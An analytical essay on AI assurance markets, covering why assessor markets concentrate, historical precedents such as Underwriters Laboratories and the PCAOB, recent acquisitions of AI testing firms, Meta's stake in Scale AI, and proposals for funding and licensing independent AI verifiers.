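Assurance markets can be concentrated without outside investors. Four organizations approve the design and condition of roughly two-thirds of the world's ships by tonnage, and none of them has outside shareholders. In AI assurance, a developer that dislikes an assessor can refuse it access, and a rich developer can buy it instead. Critics of growth investment fear that such sales will leave the market in the hands of a few owners. To judge how much investors add to concentration, one has to know why buyers choose a few firms even without them.

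### Why buyers settle on a few names

A certificate helps Porter's maker only if hotel chains recognize it. Suppose the company can sell to ten chains and earns $50,000 from each contract. If eight of them accept one assessor's certificate and two accept its rival's, the more widely accepted certificate is worth $300,000 more to the company, even if the tests behind the two are identical. Each new client then makes the popular certificate more familiar.

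Fixed costs, which an assessor pays however few clients it has, also limit the number of firms. They include writing standards, keeping tests current, and accreditation, in which an official body checks that the assessor is competent. Let S be what all clients spend in a year, m the share left after the direct costs of each job, and F the fixed costs of one firm. The number of firms that can break even is then at most

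n = S × m ÷ F

By the earlier estimate, audits of all 17 developers on the Vals index would bring in about $32 million a year. Hartwell, the hypothetical expert firm, has 35 percent of its revenue left after paying its experts. If each frontier assessor has the same margin and fixed costs of $5 million, the market can support two firms. Moving every developer up to AAL-3 would raise spending to $85 million, enough to support five. The market for auditing frontier developers is therefore likely to be concentrated regardless of who owns the auditors.

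The market for certifying agents like Porter could hold more assessors. If 18,000 companies each paid $25,000 and every assessor had the same costs as Tickbox, the hypothetical software firm, twenty could break even. But assessors partly choose F. One that has just raised $100 million can spend heavily on advertising and sales staff, well beyond what it needs to run the tests, and its rivals must match it or lose clients. The economist John Sutton argued in the early 1990s that this can keep an industry concentrated however large it grows, because the spending rises with the market. If each leading certifier spent $90 million a year instead of Tickbox's $18 million, only four could break even.

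This is one way investors' money could concentrate the market without any acquisitions. It can also reduce concentration by funding challengers. Drata, Thoropass, Delve and Comp AI all used investors' money to compete with Vanta, and without it SOC 2 software would probably have fewer sellers.

Test data favors older firms too. Alice has eight years of harmful material to draw on, and Arena has more than 10 million comparisons that show what ordinary people ask. An insurer with 1,000 policies on AI agents will learn what goes wrong sooner than one with 50. But this advantage fades faster in AI than elsewhere, because a trick that worked on the models of 2024 may not work on any today, while fire-resistance results for a brick wall stay useful for decades.

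Governments can also create a short list by accident. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began using ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies in its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. It accepted Moody's, S&P and Fitch from the start and published no clear test for joining them. It later admitted a few others, but by the early 2000s mergers had left only the original three. Congress created an open registration process in 2006. About ten agencies are now registered, yet the original three still account for around 95 percent of outstanding ratings.

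Something similar could happen with OpenAI's four embedded assessors. Other developers and state officials may choose Apollo, METR, Transluce or Goodfire because OpenAI did, and a newcomer would have trouble gaining the experience to compete with them.

### Underwriters Laboratories

In 1893 fire insurers were worried about the electric wiring at the Chicago World's Fair, and William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, came to inspect it. The next year he opened the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), with money from local insurers. They wanted to know which wires and switches would start fires, and they would pay the claims if he got it wrong.

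Manufacturers soon wanted UL's label because insurers and city electrical inspectors looked for it. Within about two decades, manufacturers' fees covered the laboratory's costs. UL thus shifted from charging the users of its findings to charging the companies it evaluated, while remaining a nonprofit.

US federal rules later strengthened UL's position. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which began work in 1971, required many employers to use approved electrical equipment. Its rules named UL and Factory Mutual, an insurers' laboratory, as examples of bodies that could approve the equipment. Other laboratories could qualify in theory, but OSHA had no procedure for recognizing them. MET Laboratories, a small Baltimore company, took OSHA to court, and in 1988 the agency opened approval to any laboratory that could prove its competence.

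An applicant must have suitable equipment, staff and procedures for inspecting factories. It must also be completely independent of the companies that make or sell what it tests and of the employers that use it. MET became the first newcomer in 1989, and about 20 organizations now hold the status. (MET itself now belongs to Eurofins, a listed group of laboratories.)

Rivals could enter because they were allowed to test to the same standards, many of which UL had written. A maker of electric drills can get its mark from UL or from a competitor, and a workplace inspector has to accept either. The reform gave manufacturers a choice, though UL still has the best-known mark. No similar reform exists yet for AI agents. AIUC wrote the AIUC-1 standard, sells the certificates and approves the outside auditors, so a rival certifier would have to persuade hotel chains to accept a different standard.

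UL moved its commercial work into a for-profit subsidiary in 2012. That company, now called UL Solutions, listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024 at $28 a share, which valued it at $5.6 billion. Its nonprofit parent sold the shares for $946 million and kept about 98 percent of the votes. UL Solutions had revenue of about $2.7 billion in 2023, so the new shareholders paid roughly $2.10 for each dollar of revenue. That is close to the price per dollar of revenue in the Hartwell deal, and about a fifteenth of what Arena's investors paid in October 2026. For those investors to triple their money, Arena must be worth far more than UL Solutions was when it listed, 130 years after UL was founded.

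### Growing by buying other laboratories

Three of the biggest listed testing companies also began with cargo, ships and insurance. Bureau Veritas started in Antwerp in 1828, giving insurers information about the condition of ships. SGS began inspecting grain shipments in the French port of Rouen in 1878. Intertek grew out of several businesses, including a marine surveyor founded in 1885 and a laboratory that Thomas Edison set up to test lamps.

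All three grew by buying smaller laboratories, together acquiring hundreds, and investors played a large part. In 1996 the private equity firm Charterhouse bought the business that became Intertek, and listed it in London in 2002. Wendel, a French investment company, took control of Bureau Veritas in 2004 and listed it in 2007.

Some of these purchases make sense for customers, such as a toy manufacturer that sells in forty countries and may prefer one supplier with laboratories in all of them. Others mainly benefit shareholders. Suppose a listed group is worth 15 times its yearly profit and buys a local laboratory with a yearly profit of $2 million for eight times that profit, or $16 million. If the group's shares keep the same multiple, the laboratory adds $30 million to the group's value, even if its testing gets no better or cheaper. Funds that resell accounting firms at a higher multiple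 use the same arithmetic.

SGS, Bureau Veritas and Intertek together have less than a fifth of the testing, inspection and certification that companies contract out. Their combined revenue was around $19 billion in 2024, while estimates of the market vary widely around $100 billion. A steel-testing laboratory in Texas does little to help a company test food in Vietnam, so a group can buy laboratories for decades without dominating any of its markets. In January 2025, SGS and Bureau Veritas discussed a merger that would have created a company worth about $30 billion, but they did not reach an agreement.

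Organizations without outside investors have also bought other firms and merged. After an explosion, factory owners in Germany set up an association in Mannheim in 1866 to inspect steam boilers. Similar associations spread across the country, became known as TÜV, and merged into a few large groups that associations still control. DNV, founded by Norwegian marine insurers in 1864 and now owned by a foundation, merged with its German rival Germanischer Lloyd in 2013.

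The large accounting firms consolidated the most. Eight firms dominated the auditing of big companies in the mid-1980s. Mergers in 1989 and 1998 reduced the number to five, and Andersen's collapse left four. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2003 that these four audited 78 percent of American public companies, which accounted for 99 percent of all public companies' sales. Partners owned every firm. The firms' clients had become multinational and wanted an auditor with offices in every country, and lenders and investors wanted an auditor they recognized.

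| Market | Leading firms | Approximate share | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings (US-registered agencies) | S&P, Moody's, Fitch | 50, 32 and 12 percent of outstanding ratings | Stock-market investors; the media company Hearst owns Fitch |
| Audits of large American companies | Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC | Nearly all of the S&P 500 | Partners |
| Ship classification | DNV, ABS, ClassNK, Lloyd's Register | Two-thirds of tonnage | Foundations and nonprofits |
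| Contracted-out testing, inspection and certification | SGS, Bureau Veritas, Intertek | Under a fifth | Mostly stock-market investors |
| Medical device certification in the EU | TÜV SÜD, BSI and about 50 others | A few large bodies lead | Associations, nonprofits and companies |
| SOC 2 reports | Hundreds of accounting firms | No dominant firm | Mostly partners |

Markets with more outside ownership are not consistently more concentrated. Ship classification and auditing are highly concentrated without outside shareholders, while the listed laboratory groups have bought the most companies and hold a modest market share. The type of official recognition seems to matter more. Any licensed accounting firm can sign a SOC 2 report, and most customers accept a report from any of them, so hundreds of firms compete. Ship insurers and port authorities accept only a short list of classifiers, and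 a new classifier has to persuade all of these insurers and authorities.

### Many certifiers and a fraudulent implant maker

A market with many certifiers can still produce weak certificates. In the European Union, the manufacturer of a hip implant or a pacemaker needs approval from a "notified body", usually a private organization that a national government has authorized. The manufacturer chooses and pays the body, which can be in any member country. Around 2012 there were roughly 80 notified bodies.

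Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, chose TÜV Rheinland to certify its breast implants. For years PIP filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, which gave PIP time to hide the silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had the implants. A French court sent PIP's founder to prison for fraud.

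TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it too. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine a company's business records, unless it had evidence that something was wrong. French civil courts nevertheless held TÜV Rheinland negligent.

This case doesn't prove that competition made TÜV Rheinland lenient. It was one of the largest and most respected certifiers, an association owned it, and it may have done roughly what the rules required. There is better evidence about competition from 2012, when undercover reporters for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and *The Daily Telegraph* approached notified bodies with a made-up hip implant, based on designs that had poisoned patients with metal particles. They found one in Slovakia that was willing to approve it. A manufacturer with a bad device needed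 only one lax certifier. This is the same problem as ratings shopping, but with eighty certifiers to choose from instead of three rating agencies.

European governments then tightened the conditions for authorizing notified bodies and required surprise inspections. When the new rules took full effect in May 2021, only about 20 bodies had qualified, and manufacturers complained of waiting more than a year. The number has since risen to about 50. A government that demands stricter assessors may have to accept fewer of them, at least temporarily, so concentration by itself is a poor measure of how well a market works. Becker and Milbourn's finding that credit ratings worsened where Fitch gained market share, though disputed, is consistent with this.

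### Who has bought the AI testing firms

Since August 2024, large companies have bought at least ten firms that test AI systems or evaluate their behavior. The prices marked "reported" come from press accounts, and the buyers did not confirm them when they announced the deals.

| Firm | Main testing work | Buyer and date of announcement | Price | What became of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
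| Robust Intelligence | Automated tests for weaknesses in models | Cisco, August 2024 | About $400 million (reported) | Part of Cisco AI Defense |
| Protect AI | Scans and attacks on models | Palo Alto Networks, April 2025 | $650–700 million (reported) | Part of Prisma AIRS |
| CalypsoAI | Simulated attacks and filters | F5, September 2025 | $180 million | F5's red-teaming and guardrail products |
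| Lakera | Attacks on agents and filters | Check Point, September 2025 | About $300 million (reported) | Part of Check Point's platform |
| SPLX | Automated red teaming | Zscaler, November 2025 | Undisclosed | Part of Zscaler's platform |
| Promptfoo | Open-source tests for AI applications | OpenAI, March 2026 | Undisclosed | Going into OpenAI Frontier; open-source version continues |
| Enkrypt AI | Risk tests and compliance checks | Anaconda, August 2026 | Undisclosed | Joining Anaconda's platform |
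| Virtue AI | Automated validation of AI systems | Fortinet, August 2026 | Undisclosed | Joining Fortinet's security products |
| Fiddler AI | Evaluation and monitoring of agents | CrowdStrike, November 2026 | $400 million (reported) | To become Falcon Observe |
| Dreadnode | Simulated attacks on models and agents | CrowdStrike, November 2026 | $95 million (reported) | Going into Falcon Guardian |

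SecurityInfoWatch reported the two August 2026 deals in *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) and *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026). *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) gives the CrowdStrike prices, citing the Wall Street Journal. CrowdStrike expected to complete the Fiddler and Dreadnode purchases by the end of its financial year.

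These deals are part of a wider run of takeovers. In *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, Kovacs (2026) counted 39 cybersecurity takeovers in September 2026 and 37 in October. Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, described buying AI tools as a theme that had defined much of the year. A big security company can sell an AI testing tool to thousands of existing customers at little extra cost, so the tool is often worth more to that company than to the firm that built it.

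Venture funds help to explain the timing of these sales. Promptfoo was independent for about two years and Protect AI for about three, well within the life of a fund. But the prices were much lower than the $4 billion that a $200 million fund with a 15 percent stake might hope for. If Protect AI sold for $675 million, such a fund would have received about $100 million, half of what its limited partners committed. Investors may have wanted the firms to grow much larger, and accepted these offers because the firms were losing ground to security vendors with similar tools.

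The purchases have barely concentrated the market, because nine different companies made them. Competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the results. If the ten firms had each had 10 percent of a market, the total would have been 1,000. After CrowdStrike combined two of them it would be 1,200, while American guidelines from 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. By the same measure the credit rating shares in the table come to about 3,700. Several competitors, including Alice and Gray Swan, remain independent. (Counting firms does overlook owners with stakes in several, such as Andreessen Horowitz, which holds shares in both Arena and Vals.)

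A more serious change is that most of the new owners sell the kind of protection recommended after testing. According to *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026), CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian will use the weaknesses that Dreadnode finds to suggest security improvements. Critics fear that certifiers will be too lenient, but a company that sells safeguards has a reason to find many weaknesses in a client's agent. It has less reason to look hard for weaknesses in the safeguard itself, so a hotel chain that wants to know whether Porter is safe behind CrowdStrike's product should ask another firm.

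Clients of these firms can generally still buy the tests, but often as part of a larger package. Neither Otto nor Deutscher reports whether a business that doesn't use CrowdStrike's platform will be able to buy Fiddler's product separately.

Some clients of other start-ups lost the product altogether because AI developers wanted the start-ups' scarce staff but had no use for their customers. Humanloop, a London company whose software helped businesses evaluate AI applications, closed its service in September 2025 after its founders and most of its staff joined Anthropic, which did not buy the software. A few months earlier, OpenAI had hired the team behind Context.ai, another maker of evaluation tools, and that firm also wound down its products.

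OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is the clearest case of an AI developer buying a company that tests its models. Promptfoo's free software sends an application large numbers of hostile prompts and records which succeed. According to *Who Owns the Trust Layer*, a newsletter from the AI company TinyFish, the software supported more than 60 model providers, ran on the user's own computer and had not been owned by any company it evaluated. The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers used it, including teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500.

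OpenAI's terms are fairly generous to those users. TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier* reports that OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source project while building Promptfoo's features for large companies into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Red teaming* now offers large customers a managed testing service and directs everyone else to the free version.

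Because the code is public, anyone can check whether it tests OpenAI's models less strictly, and a rival could copy and maintain it if OpenAI neglected it. Public code gives less protection against slower changes, such as which new attacks the developers add and which rival models they support first. If Porter's maker uses Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI model and a Google one, OpenAI now owns the tool that compares them. Andreessen Horowitz, which co-led OpenAI's funding round that month, had also invested early in Promptfoo, so it had a stake in both the buyer and the seller.

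An expert firm would be harder to replace. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes flaws in software. 智东西's *OpenAI拟收购Trail of Bits，加码网络安全业务* (2026) describes Trail of Bits as an independent consultancy with a little over 100 staff, most of them security engineers, that has published more than 100 open-source tools. If the sale went ahead, other companies could keep using the tools but might no longer be able to hire the engineers.

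Some takeovers by developers could even make outside assessment easier. Anthropic bought Opaque Systems in October (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). Opaque's technology lets AI systems work on sensitive data while the computer's hardware keeps that data hidden. The company doesn't test models, but similar methods might one day let an auditor run tests on a developer's secrets without being able to copy them.

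### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI shows what clients do when one of their rivals buys a large stake in their supplier. The company hires people to write and label the examples that developers use to train AI models. It also has an evaluation laboratory, and in February 2025 it announced that the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, had chosen it as the institute's first outside evaluator. Its customers at the time included Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, which compete with each other.

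In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent nonvoting stake in Scale. The deal valued the company at $29 billion, about twice its previous valuation. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI effort and took about ten employees with him.

Clients reacted within days. According to Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024 and planned to spend $200 million in 2025, but intended to leave and was already talking to Scale's competitors. Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were also pulling back. Developers had been sending Scale prototypes and unpublished data, and worried that Meta would learn what they were working on. Meta's lack of voting rights in Scale did little to reassure them, because the person who knew most about their projects now worked at Meta.

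OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who said OpenAI had begun reducing its work with Scale months earlier because it needed more specialized data. Just after Meta's investment, however, OpenAI's finance chief had said the company would keep using Scale. Both statements can be true if the deal sped up a decision OpenAI had nearly made.

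Scale AI survived its deal with Meta, but it cut 200 jobs, about 14 percent of its staff, in July 2025. CNBC's *Scale AI’s life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025) reports that four months later its finance chief said it still worked with all the major AI developers, but that its website no longer listed OpenAI, Google or xAI as customers. According to Scale AI's *Scale’s Next Era* (2026), the data business did best in the second half of 2025 and became profitable.

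Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that Scale's revenue was just under $1 billion in 2025, up from $870 million in 2024. That growth of less than 15 percent was slow for the industry, and before the deal Scale had reportedly expected about $2 billion for 2025. A spokesperson had earlier put the 2024 figure close to $1 billion, in which case revenue hardly grew.

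The company has meanwhile moved away from AI developers. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Scale expected its business of building AI applications for companies and governments to overtake its data business within 18 months. In December it cut dozens more jobs from the team that works with frontier developers. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a Business Insider report, names OpenAI and Google among the developers the team helps, so some of Scale's work for them may have continued or resumed.

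The people who sold to Meta did not bear these losses. The $14.3 billion was about 70 times what Google had planned to spend with Scale that year, and most of it went to existing shareholders. Similarly, if a developer offers $2 billion for an assessor with $50 million of yearly revenue, the assessor's investors can afford to lose every other client. The threat of losing clients deters such a sale only when the buyer wants to keep the business running, rather than just acquire its staff or technology.

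Clients also left Scale to protect their secrets, and nobody involved accused it of labeling data badly. Their reaction suggests that developers would quickly drop a deep auditor that a competitor had bought, because an AAL-3 auditor sees training logs and plans. It is much less certain that they would object to biased tests. Scale's evaluation laboratory kept publishing after the deal, and Scale reports producing more than 450 evaluations of over 50 models in 2025. Developers still cite several of its benchmarks, although Meta, whose models compete with theirs, owns nearly half the company. They can use a public benchmark without sharing secrets, so they have less reason to stop using it.

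Clients that left Scale spread their work among more suppliers. Labelbox, a competitor, expected hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue from departing clients, and Handshake said that demand for its services had tripled overnight. Both had reason to exaggerate, but clients could switch easily because several firms could do similar work and the contracts let them leave quickly. A frontier developer that lost its auditor this way would find few replacements, and if the market can support only two such firms, the developer might have to hire the one its competitors already use.

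## Do rules on payment and oversight matter more than ownership?

Some of the people who worry most about lenient assessors care little about who owns them. They think any assessor, whether venture-backed or nonprofit, can do honest or poor work depending on who chooses, pays and inspects it.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, is a nonprofit. Hospitals choose and pay it, and Medicare, the government health insurer for older people, accepts its approval in place of a state inspection. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2017 that about 350 hospitals had kept their accreditation in 2014 while breaking Medicare's safety rules. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared some 4,400 hospitals. Within 30 days, 10.2 percent of patients died at hospitals with private accreditation and 10.6 percent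 at hospitals that state officials had inspected, a gap the researchers did not count as significant. Hospitals that seek accreditation may differ from the rest, but a nonprofit that hospitals choose and pay has not clearly outperformed state inspectors, whom hospitals can't choose.

### Rules for auditors of any legal form

Brundage and colleagues accept both for-profit and nonprofit auditors of frontier AI, and their rules concern the auditor's relationship with the developer. The fee should never depend on the findings, and auditors should keep consulting strictly separate from auditing. The person who leads an audit should own no shares in the developer, and other team members should disclose any they own. Staff who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, should wait out a cooling-off period. If a long wait would leave too few experts, a recent employee of the developer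 could do a narrow technical job without leading the audit.

They also want auditors to avoid depending on one client, which is harder to arrange. Rules in other fields often cap one client's share at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's yearly fees. If two auditors split the 17 developers on the Vals index equally, and every developer paid the same, each client would supply about 12 percent of its auditor's fees. With five auditors, the share would be about 29 percent. Adding auditors therefore makes each one more dependent on each client, unless they all have other income. Brundage and colleagues suspect that frontier auditing needs a higher limit.

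Even an auditor paid a fixed fee hopes for the next contract. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, large business customers, a regulator-run fund, and an industry levy. They recommend none of these because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. In November, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) still described developers as choosing and paying for their own evaluations.

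The last part of the proposal is an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. To make capture less likely, several governments would share the power to appoint and remove board members, and many members would come from outside both AI and auditing.

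Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that these rules would govern, including Apollo Research, AIUC and UL Solutions. Accepting for-profit auditors suits these employers, but the limits on consulting and dependence would cost them money.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum turned several of these ideas into AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations. Transluce's *Governance* page dates it to December 4, 2025. Evaluators that follow AEF-1 must confirm that the developer had no organizational or financial control over them, and must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The Forum lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio among the standard's early users.

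Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in the checklist. It covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so someone who left last month or holds a job offer would pass. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while the checklist answer was still "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, and its disclosures are his source.

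AEF-1 also forbids the developer under assessment from controlling the assessor, but it doesn't forbid control by the developer's rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Under AEF-1, Goodfire would have to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds, but could continue assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

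By the same reading, the ban on control would not apply to a venture fund that owns part of both the assessor and the developer, as Andreessen Horowitz does with Vals and OpenAI. The general duty to disclose conflicts might still apply.

Bak-Coleman doubts that any such standard can deal with an evaluator's hope of a future invitation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends contracts with clear access rights, so that a developer can't restrict access halfway through a review. That protects the current review but not the next one. The Forum's September letter goes further than AEF-1 by calling for funding that continues after an evaluator reaches an unflattering conclusion. Rayan Krishnan of Vals and Rajiv Dattani of AIUC both signed it in a personal capacity, so some founders with venture investors are willing to support strict rules in public. However, neither company is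 among OpenAI's embedded assessors, so for now they risk little by signing.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays an assessor comes from Gujarat, India, where the state required polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their air and water pollution and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 of these factories. For two years, 233 worked under new rules while the others continued as before.

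Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Engineers re-measured a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the researchers measured 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Factories under the new rules then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules and reported more honestly under the new ones, so differences in ownership can't explain the result.

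The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers made several at once. The fixed fee was also higher than many factories had been paying, which may have let auditors take measurements properly.

In the leniency model, where an assessor weighs lost fees against the risk of exposure, random assignment nearly eliminates the chance of losing a client over a bad finding. Re-checks raise the risk of exposure. If somebody re-checks one report in five and catches half the omissions, the chance of exposure is at least 10 percent, instead of the 2 percent assumed earlier. Leniency is then profitable only for an assessor with fewer than four clients paying equal fees, down from 20. Re-checks also reveal errors within months, before a venture fund has had time to sell its shares.

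Re-checking an AI system is harder than re-checking a chimney because, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out, the same input can produce different outputs. Suppose Porter leaks a guest's details once in a thousand attempts. An honest auditor sends 520 messages and finds no leaks. A second auditor who sends another 520 has a 41 percent chance of finding at least one. A fair re-check would therefore need many more messages and have to compare failure rates instead of single results.

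Random assignment would also stop developers from choosing who sees their secrets, which they would resist, partly for good reasons. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the licensing body check the physical and computer security of every verifier beforehand.

### A common pool for AI assessments

Kalkar and colleagues have produced the most detailed design for a pool for AI. A law would require companies to pay yearly fees in advance, on a sliding scale. An administrator independent of companies and verifiers would choose the verifier for each job and pay it. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original verifier could veto. Another part would help new verifiers get started. Verifiers could not sell advice or repairs to the companies they examine.

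The cost would be small for the largest developers. OpenAI's March revenue was equivalent to about $24 billion a year. Auditing all 17 developers, at the earlier estimate of $32 million, would cost about 0.13 percent of that, and AAL-3 audits for all 17, at $85 million, would cost 0.35 percent.

One precedent is American drug regulation, in which companies have paid fees toward the government's review of their products since 1992. Kalkar and colleagues also cite the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the American government and the motor industry and keeps its research reviewers separate from these sponsors. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputes over posts, is a weaker model. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta to refill the trust.

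A shared fund paid for by developers would have a similar weakness, because developers as a group would still have an interest in mild assessments. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies contribute to such a fund, with the first money coming through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. This could start without a law, and it would at least loosen the link between one developer and one assessor. The Federation of American Scientists prefers an independent clearinghouse that would both accredit evaluators and fund them.

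A pool also gives its administrator a lot of power. Sharing out work evenly would pay a careful verifier no more than a mediocre one, but rewarding quality requires somebody to judge it, and verifiers will try to influence that person. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the licensing body inspect a mix of random, high-stakes and disputed cases, and make verifiers redo faulty work at their own expense. Chowdhury runs Humane Intelligence, a public benefit company that evaluates AI, so her firm might receive money from such a pool.

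### The record of the PCAOB

Both papers use the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) as an example. Congress created it in 2002, after Enron collapsed, to inspect auditors. Congress let companies keep paying their auditors but had a committee of outside directors, rather than managers, choose them. The lead partner on an audit must be replaced after five years. The PCAOB inspects the biggest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and can fine or bar them. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the PCAOB.

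Inspection seems to improve audits. Some countries long refused to admit PCAOB inspectors, so Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, could compare foreign auditors who faced inspection with others who did not. Those who faced it were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak financial controls.

However, it has not made auditors reliable. In 2023 the PCAOB's inspectors found that auditors had signed off without enough evidence in 46 percent of the audits they examined. In 2024 the figure was 39 percent overall and 20 percent at the four largest firms. Inspectors choose some audits because they are riskier, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The inspectors have also had scandals. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 after its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, partly through former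 board employees whom KPMG had hired. A cooling-off period would delay such hiring.

Political support for the PCAOB has weakened too. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to fold it into the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the plan failed only because it broke the Senate's rules for budget bills. *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants to change how it inspects firms. In June 2026 the board also proposed dropping a rule that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to judge their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) describes the board's plan in August to close the office that represents investors. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh,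 2026) reports a 2027 budget of $350 million, about an eighth less than in 2025.

Some of these changes may be harmless. But an AI inspector set up the same way would face the same politics. A venture fund that backs an inspector for ten years can't know whether it will still be strict when the fund sells its stake.

### Licensed verifiers

Several American lawmakers have chosen to license assessors. Under the independent verification organization (IVO) model, the government sets a required outcome, for example that an AI system must not help people build biological weapons. It then licenses several private verifiers, each of which develops its own way of checking. Developers hire one of them, and the government can revoke the license of a verifier that fails.

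The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Dean Ball, a policy analyst, compares his version to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. Supporters argue that officials know too little about frontier AI to write detailed rules, and that such rules would soon be out of date. They also argue that competition should reward verifiers who find better methods.

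The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) objects that competition will also reward leniency, because developers would normally choose and pay their verifiers. The license lets the government punish a lenient verifier, but only if someone notices the leniency. The laws passed so far have done little about this problem.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Who needs an assessment | Who approves the assessors |
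|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill; not law | The largest frontier developers, every six months in the July text | Commerce Department |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | No named body; auditors must be competent and financially independent |
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency |
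| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026; pilot | Nobody; companies may volunteer | Consumer protection department, up to five assessors |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill places more duties on larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces it to a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Kalkar and colleagues note that the draft would have protected verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct. Such protection might persuade more firms to assess dangerous systems, but it also reduces what a careless report could cost the verifier and its owners.

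OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Congress has moved slowly, however. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that her version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force. It would set no binding federal safety standards. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

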